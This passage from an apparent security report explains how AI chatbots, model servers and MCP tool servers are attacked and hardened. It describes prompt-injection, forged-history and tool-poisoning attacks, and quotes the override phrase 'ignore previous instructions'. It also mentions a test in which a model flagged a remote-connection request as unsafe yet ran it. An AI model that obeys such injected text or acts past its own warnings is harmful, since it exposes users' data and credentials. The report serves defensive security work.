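The cloud systems had monitoring from earlier, non-agent applications, but it flagged nothing because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. Step 9 is meant to find this kind of failure.

The second product let customers build chatbot agents and publish them at public addresses. The attacker in this test was an ordinary customer. Customers were allowed to run their own Python code, so the testers checked whether that code could reach anything beyond the customer's agent. The model flagged a request to open a remote connection as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran the code anyway. A model that refused such requests wouldn't have solved the problem, because a debugging page ran customers' code without using the model.

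That code ran in a container with unrestricted outgoing connections. The testers found security certificates, addresses of internal services and files left over from earlier sessions in the container. A customer might have been able to read files left by a previous one. The paper presents these findings as ways an attacker could go further but doesn't report that the testers did so.

To judge whether agents had improved, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's design and code as of February 2026. They found many more defences, including lists of approved senders, containers for tools and checks on add-ons, but still considered it vulnerable. OpenClaw usually runs with its user's full permissions, and its main session runs outside a container by default. Hidden instructions could therefore, in theory, make the agent switch off its own protections. Its permission rules also apply at several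 overlapping levels, so users can easily weaken them by mistake.

This is a reasonable assessment of OpenClaw, but it isn't a before-and-after comparison, and the paper reports no new test of either proprietary product. Eykholt and colleagues argue that OpenClaw is representative because companies often copy or adapt open-source projects.

### Why one failed prompt attack proves little

Suppose a tester sends the shop's assistant one malicious prompt and it refuses. If the attack works 2% of the time, a refusal was 98% likely, so the tester has learned almost nothing.

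If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, the chance of at least one success is:

- 18% over 10 attempts
- 87% over 100 attempts
- 98% over 200 attempts

A tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this attack succeed at least once. A run of 100 failures is still consistent with a success rate of almost 3%.

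The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but real attempts may not be. If 2% of an attacker's prompts always work and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen prompt 100 times still gives a 2% chance of success, while sending 100 different ones gives about 87%. The formula also overstates the attacker's chance of success if a filter blocks every version of an attack or the server bans the caller after ten tries.

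Attackers can do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal and change the next prompt. At a 2% success rate per attempt, an attacker needs about 114 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Once they have improved the prompt enough to work 10% of the time, they need only about 22 more attempts for the same chance. The bug-fixing assistant made it easy to learn this way because it posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed. An attacker could practise on their own repository, where no victim would see the failures, and then file a single refined issue against the target.

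OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting attack success rates instead of a pass or fail, and warns against dismissing a rare result if the harm would be serious. It also advises testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth. An owner might accept a 2% success rate for attacks that make a chatbot write a rude poem, but not for attacks that make it issue refunds, unless the refund tool makes its own checks.

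### How often scanners are wrong

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scanners for tool servers. The researchers used AI agents to turn public code repositories into working servers, and collected 64,611 different ones, more than half of which they could test while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were genuine. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

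A warning that applies to 97 servers in 100 can't help an owner decide which one to fix first. A server can have several alerts, and only one needs to be right for the server to have a flaw, so the result doesn't mean that fewer than half of the servers had one. The researchers also ran the servers themselves, so the figures don't describe how owners configure servers on the internet.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools on the source code of 100 tool servers. An alert counted as confirmed only if a person reproduced the effect on an isolated machine.

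| Tool | Method | Alerts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | Compares each tool's code with its description | 2 | 0 |
| Semgrep | Fixed rules for dangerous code | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Plain language model | Reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model with code analysis and filters | 150 | 124 (83%) |

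Each kind of tool made different mistakes. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that an attacker couldn't reach, AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as leaks, and the plain model suggested attacks that combined unrelated tools. The researchers built SCAN-MCP, so it needs an independent test. Some of its 26 unconfirmed alerts may be genuine, because the researchers couldn't set up every outside service that the servers needed.

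The percentages measure only false alarms, and reducing those can increase the number of missed flaws. With its filters switched off, SCAN-MCP produced 519 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed alerts, but also 44 genuine flaws, about a quarter of the total confirmed. AI-Infra-Guard had a much higher rate of false alarms but found 43 flaws that SCAN-MCP didn't report, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a server is safe.

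Some flaws appear only when an attacker combines tools. One server had a tool that wrote files and another that ran commands but rejected dangerous ones. An attacker could write a forbidden command into a file with the first tool and run the file with the second, because the second tool checked only the text of the request. SCAN-MCP found 19 confirmed combinations of this kind on nine of the 100 servers, and the three commercial or open-source scanners found none.

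Scanners can also miss servers designed to attack their users. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected only 4, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard also had limited success. Both scanners may have improved since, but the test shows why a scanner that looks for suspicious descriptions can't verify what a tool does.

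### What scanners find well

Scanners are most reliable when they check facts they can observe directly. AppSec Santa, which audited tool servers, points out that a missing login is such a fact, so checking for it produces fewer false alarms than searching code for suspicious patterns. The same applies to a software version, an open port or a published list of tools.

Totals from automated scans can mislead even when each finding is correct. Padilla ran automated tests on 414 live tool servers and found no OAuth on 380 (91.8%), but some of these used a fixed token or key instead. The tests also left out servers that rejected the first request because it had no login. Zhou and colleagues included such servers and found OAuth on about 30%.

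For less obvious flaws, Padilla's software gave each result a confidence score from 0 to 100. A match with suspicious text scored below 40, and the software left it out of the standard report. Padilla reviewed results scoring 70 or higher by hand and was left with 68 reportable flaws. The evidence for one of them was that a server normally responded in 0.3 seconds but took 11.9 seconds when told to contact the cloud metadata service. That delay suggests the server tried to connect, but doesn't show that it obtained credentials.

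Language models can review far more code than people can, though they also have trouble judging what matters. In Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All*, two TrendAI researchers describe how they ran AI agents over more than 19,000 repositories of tool servers:

1. The first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. A second agent, told to remove errors, kept over 15,000.
3. A third agent, built on a different model, examined a random sample of 2,287 of those and kept 438.
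4. The researchers checked the 438 by hand and confirmed 93, or 21%.

More than half of the 438 findings were wrong or irrelevant in context. The agent sometimes reported that an attacker could inject a command to change a database, even though the server already let every caller change it. In 17% of cases, the agent also disregarded the researchers' instruction to ignore missing logins.

The estimate of about 770 vulnerabilities across the 19,000 repositories comes from multiplying a rate per alert by a number of repositories. Applying the rate to the 15,000 alerts from which the sample was drawn gives about 610. Neither figure includes flaws that the agents missed. The third agent used a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

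A scanner examining the shop also lacks context. It can detect that a stranger can read order records, but it can't determine whether the shop meant to publish them or how large a refund the assistant should be able to give. Someone has to ask the shop, then exploit the flaw to see what it leads to.

### AI agents as penetration testers

A capable agent can do some of that work, because it can attempt an attack, look at the result and choose what to try next. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ten professionals, six existing agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found 9 genuine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid, so its rate of false alarms was far lower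 than that of most scanners. According to the paper, ARTEMIS automatically sorts its findings before submitting them.

The closest test on web applications comes from Wiz and the AI security company Irregular. They built ten challenges from real incidents, including login bypasses, exposed passwords and server-side request forgery. AI agents solved nine of them, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*.

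The agents were less efficient when they had to search a broad area with no set starting point, which is how an external assessment begins. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes them jumping between sites and testing superficial problems, while the human tester concentrated on promising signs. Each success still cost only about $1 to $10. The agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents are probably better at this. In February 2026, CodeWall's agent picked out the vulnerable function in McKinsey's Lilli without human help.

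Cheap agents make it practical to repeat a test after every update instead of once a year. The owner still has to set limits, preferably with network rules that stop the agent from contacting anything outside the agreed scope. These studies cover ordinary networks and websites, so they provide little evidence of how well an agent can test another model for prompt injection.

### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS as checklists

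Testers often plan their work from published lists so they don't forget a type of attack. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The table lists the ten risks in the order SC Media reported, with the assessment steps that cover them.

| Risk | Meaning | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model act against its operator's intentions | 7 |
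| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches the wrong person | 3, 4, 7 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| Supply chain | A model or component from someone else is unsafe | Not covered |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker alters a model or the data it learns from | Not covered |
| Unbounded consumption | Callers can use too much computing power or money | 8 |
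| Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | Not covered |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders obtain instructions, tool details or other hidden text | 6, 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind retrieval has flaws | 4 |
| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output too much | 7 |

The three risks that the steps don't cover are hard to assess from outside and need a review of how the owner chose, trained and uses the model.

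The ranking mainly reflects expert opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of it and recorded incidents for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking were based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but such databases would undercount prompt injection even if nobody defended against it. OpenClaw's advisories also undercount it. A tester should decide how much time to spend on prompts based on what the assistant can do, not on the ranking.

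OWASP's language-model list has no separate entry for a missing login or a missing ownership check, although such faults exposed the most data in the published chatbot cases. A tester who used only this list at McHire could have spent the whole time on Olivia's prompts and never tried the staff login. OWASP covers these faults in its older lists for websites and APIs. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, covers systems in which the model uses tools and keeps a memory between sessions.

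MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with countermeasures and real cases, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It is organised by attackers' methods instead of types of risk. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of work, many of them concerning agents, in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. ATLAS is now updated monthly and has a filter that separates established techniques from emerging ones.

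This makes it useful for step 9, since defenders can go through an attack technique by technique and check whether they would have noticed each one. MITRE CTID (2026), the organisation's threat research centre, analysed attacks on OpenClaw this way to find techniques that attackers depend on and defenders could therefore block.

ATLAS had no technique named after MCP in mid-2026, according to the security company Akto, so testers have to look for attacks on tool servers under broader headings such as the misuse of an agent's tools. Neither ATLAS nor the Top 10 specifies how many times to try an attack or what result is acceptable. Testers can find procedures in OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which Srivastava describes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* as a method for testing the application, model, data and infrastructure. The owner still has to decide which results are serious enough to delay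 a launch.

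## How exposed AI services are hardened

Most controls that protect an AI service are older than language models. A login, a firewall and timely updates would have prevented many of the published attacks and leaks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, gives a new reason to apply these controls quickly. CISA has responded to numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents exploit familiar kinds of flaws, but they let attackers target more organisations and try more ways into each one.

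It makes sense to start with the controls that remove the most risk. An owner first decides whether the service needs to be publicly reachable, then who may use it, and then what each user may do. Filters for malicious prompts come last because they are the least dependable.

### Taking a service off the public internet

Owners can keep attackers from sending requests to a service by limiting where it can be reached from. If one person uses a model on one machine, the server can listen only on the loopback address. A tool server may not need a network connection, because MCP has a local mode in which the client starts the server as a program on the same machine. If several people need the service, the owner can put it on a private network and have the firewall accept connections only from approved addresses.

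This would have protected the open Ollama servers that researchers have repeatedly counted, and it would have stopped strangers from sending image links to LMDeploy. It also gives the owner more time to install an update when a flaw becomes public.

The owner has to check from outside whether the service is reachable, because Docker can publish a port despite a firewall rule and a tunnel can forward traffic to a loopback address. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends regular scans for tool servers, including unapproved ones. Comparing each scan with the last one helps because these servers sometimes change ports.

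A private service still needs a login, because an intruder on an employee's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can, and a malicious web page could reach OpenClaw's loopback gateway through the owner's browser. Network rules also don't protect an agent from a malicious email it reads while doing a task.

### When a chatbot has to stay public

A shop's chatbot needs a public address only for its web page and API. The model server, tool server and database can accept connections only from the shop's own systems, and the administration panel can accept them only from staff. In several of the published chatbot cases, the researchers got in through something customers didn't need to reach, such as the administration panel at the organisation SRLabs left unnamed or the supplier's staff login at McHire.

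CISA accepts that some systems must stay online and asks their owners to add other controls. For a public chatbot, the most useful control is to give anonymous visitors less access than logged-in customers. Before login, a shop's assistant can answer from the shop's published pages, with no tools. After login, it can also look up orders. An attacker who takes full control of the anonymous version can make it write something embarrassing and use up some of the model budget, but can't use it to look up orders.

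Customer reviews need separate treatment because strangers write them. The shop can leave them out of the assistant's search index. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that separates text from strangers from the owner's content.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An assistant that issues refunds probably wouldn't meet that standard. Many shops will want one anyway, and the other controls determine how much money they could lose.

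### Requiring a login

A login limits the service to callers who can prove who they are. It would have stopped strangers from reading Deloitte's document store and using the tool servers in the Wiz survey. The login has to cover every function on the port, which vLLM's own key does not. One solution is a web proxy that rejects any request without valid credentials before it reaches the model software.

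A fixed API key works for whoever holds it until the owner replaces it. Kaspersky recommends short-lived tokens tied to individual users, so that a stolen token soon expires and can be traced to its user in the logs. For administrators, CISA recommends a second proof of identity that a phishing site can't capture. Requiring a second proof would have stopped Carroll and Curry from logging in to McHire with the password 123456.

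The login check can contain a flaw, as LiteLLM's did. An attacker may also log in as a customer, since anyone can open an account with an online shop.

### What MCP requires of a server with a login

MCP still leaves the login optional. If a server's owner chooses the standard OAuth method, the July 2026 rules ask for more than the usual exchange of a code for a token:

1. The server rejects any request without a token and tells the client where to find the login service it trusts.
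2. When the client sends the user to that login service, it names the tool server for which it wants a token.
3. On every request, the server checks that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this particular server.
4. If the token doesn't cover the requested action, the server refuses and can name the missing permission. The client can then ask the user for it.

The check in step 3 prevents a token for one service from working at another. Suppose the shop's staff calendar and its refund tool use the same login service. Without the check, a thief who stole a calendar token could use it to issue refunds.

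Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids tool servers from passing the client's token on to other systems. To call another service, a tool server must get a separate token from that service's own login system. TrendAI appears to break this rule by recommending that the server use the caller's validated token for its own onward calls. Its aim is sound: each request should run with one user's rights instead of a shared password that can read everything. The server can do this with a separate token for each user.

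The July fixes are mandatory only for owners who have chosen to follow the authorisation rules, although *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes them as "non-negotiable requirements".

### Why adding OAuth is not enough

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found at least one flaw in the OAuth setup of each, mostly in how clients register. MCP requires the login service to send codes only to a callback address that exactly matches a registered one, but this doesn't help if attackers can register any address.

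A related problem affects tool servers that log in to an outside service under a single fixed client ID. The outside service receives the same ID for every client, so it can't distinguish a familiar client from one that an attacker has just registered. MCP therefore requires the tool server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards the login. The approval page must name the site that will receive the authorization code, but this only helps if the user reads it.

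MCP's developers plan to remove open registration. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so it can remain in the protocol until at least July 2027. Owners who don't need to accept unknown clients can turn off open registration now and register their clients by hand.

Even with a perfect OAuth setup, a token that shows the caller is a customer with permission to read orders normally doesn't list which orders belong to them.

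### Authorising each tool call

The tool has to check in ordinary code that an order belongs to the logged-in customer, by searching only that customer's orders. If order 5012 belongs to someone else, the search finds nothing, however convincing the prompt was. The same kind of ownership check would have prevented McHire from returning other applicants' records and Langflow from running other users' workflows.

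Permissions have to be checked on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up customer accounts and relies on permissions it checked when it started. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent and uses the old permissions to reach account functions, then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Tools should also reject inputs that make no sense for the task. The NSA recommends checking each input against a defined format and range, and limiting its size. For example, a refund tool can reject any amount above the price of the order.

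These checks can't detect a request that the user is allowed to make but didn't want. If a planted instruction makes the assistant cancel the customer's own order, the ownership check passes. For actions that are costly or hard to undo, the shop can ask the customer to confirm on an ordinary web page that the model doesn't write. IBM's testers showed that hidden text can defeat human approval, so the page has to show exactly what will happen.

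### Keeping the conversation on the server

A chatbot that accepts the conversation history from the browser lets visitors rewrite earlier messages. The browser can instead send only the new message and a session token, while the server loads the earlier messages from its own storage. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied did this, and others used a storage feature from the model provider. Either method would have prevented history forging in the eight vulnerable plugins and in Eurostar's chatbot.

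Visitors can still lie in a new message, but the model receives the lie as a visitor's claim, not as an operator's instruction. The server must also check that each conversation belongs to the person requesting it, or the fix for forgery could let visitors read each other's conversations. Stored conversations can also leak, as the Sears databases did, so the owner should delete them once they are no longer useful.

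### Narrow tools and short-lived credentials

An attacker who controls the model can use every tool it has, so each tool should do as little as the task allows. A tool that returns the status of one order is much safer than one that runs any database query. The order tool's database account should be able to read only the orders table. Limiting tools this way wouldn't have fixed the open tool servers in the Wiz survey, but strangers would have found less on them.

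The NSA gives an example of overly broad permissions. Users of a tool server for GitHub granted it access to all their repositories, so a malicious tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Separate permissions for each repository would have limited the damage.

Credentials should also expire quickly. The sign-on cookie stolen from a Paradox.ai developer was valid for months. A token that lasted 15 minutes would probably have expired before anyone could buy it. Short lifetimes don't help against an attacker who is already inside the service, because the attacker can request a new token whenever the service can.

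A tool that is harmless at first may later become malicious. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool server presented an innocent description at installation and changed it after the second use. The new description made the user's agent hand over WhatsApp messages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a list of approved tools and versions. Clients should also ask for approval again when a tool's description changes, but many don't.

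### Isolation and outgoing connections

Isolation limits what an intruder can do after breaking in. The owner runs each service in its own container or virtual machine, under an account with few rights, and blocks its access to files and networks it doesn't need. The NSA recommends that the operating system enforce separate restrictions for each tool.

Outgoing connections deserve as much attention as incoming ones. The owner can send all outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed destinations. A chatbot API may need to reach its model and its tool server, and nothing else. Such a rule would have blocked several of the published attacks at different stages:

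- LMDeploy could not have fetched an image link that led to the cloud metadata service. The proxy checks every connection, so it would also have blocked the redirects that got past LMDeploy's first fix.
- Ollama could not have uploaded a model full of stolen memory to the attacker's computer.
- The intruders on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys could not have sent out the credentials they gathered.

The weak point is the list of permitted destinations. If an agent needs access to GitHub, an attacker can have it send stolen data to their own GitHub repository. Data can also leave in the chatbot's reply, which outgoing proxies don't inspect. For example, the reply might include a link that sends the customer's address to an attacker's website when clicked. The shop can prevent this by displaying links only to its own site.

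### Keeping secrets out of the service

Many AI services keep passwords and provider keys in a settings file or in environment variables, where any flaw that exposes files or memory also exposes them. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi decoy searched for such files in every likely directory. It is safer to store passwords and keys in a separate secrets manager and have the service fetch only what it needs, when it needs it. Keys should never be in the prompt or in the code that a website sends to browsers. One chatbot plugin sent its owners' OpenAI keys to every visitor.

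The Ollama memory leak would have been less damaging on a machine with no cloud passwords in its environment. It would still have exposed recent conversations, and it could have exposed any secret in use at the time, because a program has to hold a secret in memory at least briefly to use it.

A model proxy has to use provider keys on behalf of others, so anyone who controls the proxy can use them too. Owners can give each proxy its own provider account with a low spending limit, so that a thief gets access to that account and not the company's main one. Kaspersky similarly recommends separate tokens for models and tool servers.

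### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit restricts how many requests or tokens a caller can use in a given time, and a spending limit stops the service when charges reach a set amount. Both reduce what LLMjacking can cost, but they don't keep an attacker out.

Suppose the shop pays an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The assistant normally handles 1,000 conversations a day at 5,000 tokens each, so it uses 5 million tokens and costs $50 a day, or 5 cents per conversation.

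An attacker then sends 50 requests at a time, around the clock, and each uses 100 tokens a second:

- 50 × 100 = 5,000 tokens a second
- 5,000 × 86,400 seconds = 432 million tokens a day
- 432 × $10 = $4,320 a day

Including the normal $50, the shop pays $4,370 a day, or $13,110 if nobody notices over a three-day weekend. A cap of $150 a day limits the bill for those three days to $450. The bill is proportional to the price, so at $1 per million tokens the uncapped weekend would cost $1,311.

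With the cap in place, the attacker, who spends $180 an hour, can start at midnight and use up the day's budget in 50 minutes, leaving customers without an assistant until the next day. A second limit of 25 cents a day for each customer fixes most of this. It allows a customer five ordinary conversations, and an attacker would need 400 accounts to use up the $100 between normal spending and the cap. Anonymous visitors are harder to limit because they can change addresses, so they should share a separate, smaller budget.

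Spending can also exceed a cap if the software checks the budget only before each request. For example, 50 requests already in progress could add at most $5 if each is limited to 10,000 tokens, but much more without that limit.

The shop should set a spending cap with the model provider as well as in its own proxy. A thief with LiteLLM's master key can create new virtual keys with new budgets, and one with the provider key can bypass the proxy. The owner of an Ollama server has no provider bill to cap, but can limit simultaneous requests and the length of each answer.

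### Patching

The fast attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow and LMDeploy show that owners of exposed services may have only hours or days to install updates that fix known flaws, so a monthly schedule is too slow. If an owner can't patch a system quickly, CISA recommends taking it offline or adding other protection. A model proxy is easier to protect if the company can do without it for an evening.

Owners can't update software they have forgotten about. NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every agent and tool, with its version and update history. It also warns that the developers of many popular tool servers no longer maintain them, so they won't release a fix when someone finds a flaw. It's worth checking whether a tool server is still maintained before installing it.

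Updating doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has disclosed, and it doesn't cancel stolen keys.

### Logs and alerts

Ordinary monitoring often misses attacks on a tool server because the server's requests to the database look normal. TrendAI adds that when all users share one stored credential, the database's logs show every request under the same account.

The useful evidence of an attack is in the AI service's own records. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs and the caller's identity. For agents that can run commands, Wiz also recommends keeping the prompts, because a request for cloud credentials looks suspicious in plain text even if the network traffic doesn't. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal it before it succeeds.

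This suggests a few specific alerts for the shop. A customer asking for ten orders that aren't theirs is almost certainly a sign of an attack, as is a tool server trying to reach the cloud metadata service when it has no reason to. Spending at three times the usual rate could be due to an attack or a successful sale, so someone has to check.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing agents from editing their own logs and setting rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The rules should be automatic because an agent like the one on the AWS decoy works faster than most security teams could respond. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and NSA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents involving agents, from preparation to reporting.

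Detailed logs have a cost. They contain customers' messages, so they need the same protection as the customer database.

### The shop assistant before and after

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Sends the whole conversation | Sends the new message and a session token |
| Chatbot API | Passes the conversation to the model | Checks the session and the customer's budget, then loads the stored conversation |
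| Model server | Has a public address and no login | Accepts requests only from the chatbot API, over a private network |
| Model's tools | Order lookup for everyone | None before login, order lookup after it |
| Tool server | Accepts any order number from any caller | Requires a short-lived token for the customer and searches only that customer's orders |
| Database account | Permanent password, can read and change every table | Temporary credential, can read order status only |
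| Outgoing connections | Anywhere | Listed destinations only |
| Reply | Any link or script | Text, with links only to the shop's own site |
| Records | Web traffic | Each prompt and tool call, in logs the assistant can't change |

Suppose a logged-in visitor tries to see order 5012, which belongs to someone else. They add a forged message from the shop to their conversation history, but the chatbot API ignores any history sent by the browser. They then claim to be the manager. The model may accept this and call the lookup tool for order 5012, but the tool searches only the visitor's own orders and returns nothing. The model might make up a delivery date, but it has no real one to reveal. The visitor can't call the tool server directly either, because it has no public address.

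The hardened assistant can still give wrong answers, and anyone who steals a customer's password can still see that customer's orders. Its owner also has to maintain the tokens, the list of destinations and the alerts. A small shop may do better to leave out the order lookup and link to its existing order page, which requires a login.

### How much prompt filters help

A prompt filter checks the text sent to the model, or the model's output, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Some filters search for known phrases, and others use a second, usually smaller, language model.

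David C is wary of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* makes a similar argument about filters that use a model. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or a role-play that the filter's small model doesn't understand but the larger main model does. A filter as capable as the main model would close that gap but make every request slower and more expensive. These arguments explain why filters have gaps but don't establish how often attacks get through, and a filter that stops most attacks is still useful.

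Attackers who adapt still have the advantage. Rewording a request was enough to get cloud credentials from one agent in the Wiz survey. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and an attacker rewords each one, the chance that at least one of 45 attempts gets through is 90%. If the service blocks the account after five detected attempts, the chance falls to 23%. Using detections to trigger a block is therefore much more effective than only filtering each attempt, although an attacker who can open new accounts gets five more attempts with each one.

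Stricter instructions and clear labels on outside text have similar limits. In the plugin study, injected prompts made chatbots do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when the plugin gave outside text too much authority, and in 0% to 25% when it labelled the text properly. That is a large improvement for almost no effort. But hardened instructions did little to stop attackers from misusing tools, which would cause most of the damage. The study also includes a prototype that strengthens the instructions for each tool.

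David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix and warns against products that claim to stop it. He concludes developers should limit what the system can do, with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

The rule that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading would put a firm limit on the harm. But its author conceded that it would also "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a news site. How much an agent loses depends on its task. The shop's assistant would lose almost nothing, because a customer's own rights are enough to look up that customer's order. An agent that reads email from strangers and then books travel or pays invoices would lose most of its usefulness. Its owner can let it prepare a payment and have a person approve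 it, but that saves less time.

Filters make sense in both cases, alongside the other controls. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends them, as one layer of defense among several that gives partial protection.

### Safer defaults or more duties for operators

Most official guidance is written for operators. CISA can give binding orders to US federal agencies, but its advice to everyone else is voluntary, as are the ten practices for agent incidents. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, beginning with a concept paper in August 2025. This guidance can help a company with a security team, but it is unlikely to reach someone who installed Ollama at home and opened a port two years ago.

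Software makers can protect people who never change the settings by making the defaults secure. David C credits better defaults, among other things, with making SQL injection rare on websites after a decade of breaches, though LiteLLM and McKinsey's Lilli both had SQL injection flaws in 2026.

After the developers of the most popular chatbot plugin moved the chat history to their own server, the share of plugin websites where attackers could forge it fell from 77% in August 2024 to 33% in April 2025. Some of the fall may reflect growth in plugins that were never vulnerable, and some owners may not have installed the update. Still, the change probably protected thousands of sites whose owners did not know about the problem.

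In the samples that Hou and colleagues tested, under 1% of Open WebUI servers answered requests from strangers, compared with 80% of servers running Ollama, which has no built-in login. People use the two programs differently, so Open WebUI's login may not explain the whole gap. By default, Ollama listens only on loopback, but that protection ends if the owner changes the setting.

OpenClaw has a stronger default, because it doesn't listen beyond loopback without a login. This probably helps explain why most of the exposed copies Censys found in January 2026 required a token, though nobody has published a comparison with earlier versions. The login requirement couldn't protect owners from flaws in how the gateway checked its callers. The same limit applies to n8n, where about two thirds of exposed copies ran versions with a critical flaw. Those owners needed updates, which software makers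 could install automatically.

MCP's developers have made the login safer but left it optional. Making it compulsory would be a mistake for some servers, such as one that offers public weather forecasts. The libraries that people use to build tool servers could instead follow OpenClaw and refuse to listen on a public address without a login, unless the owner explicitly marks the server as public. Offering a login isn't enough. TrendAI examined projects built on FastMCP, a popular library with a login feature, and found that very few used the login.

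A software maker can require a login, limit the length of requests and keep the chat history on the server by default, but it doesn't know which customer owns a given order or how large a refund a shop will give. Only the operator can write those rules, and the tool has to enforce them.
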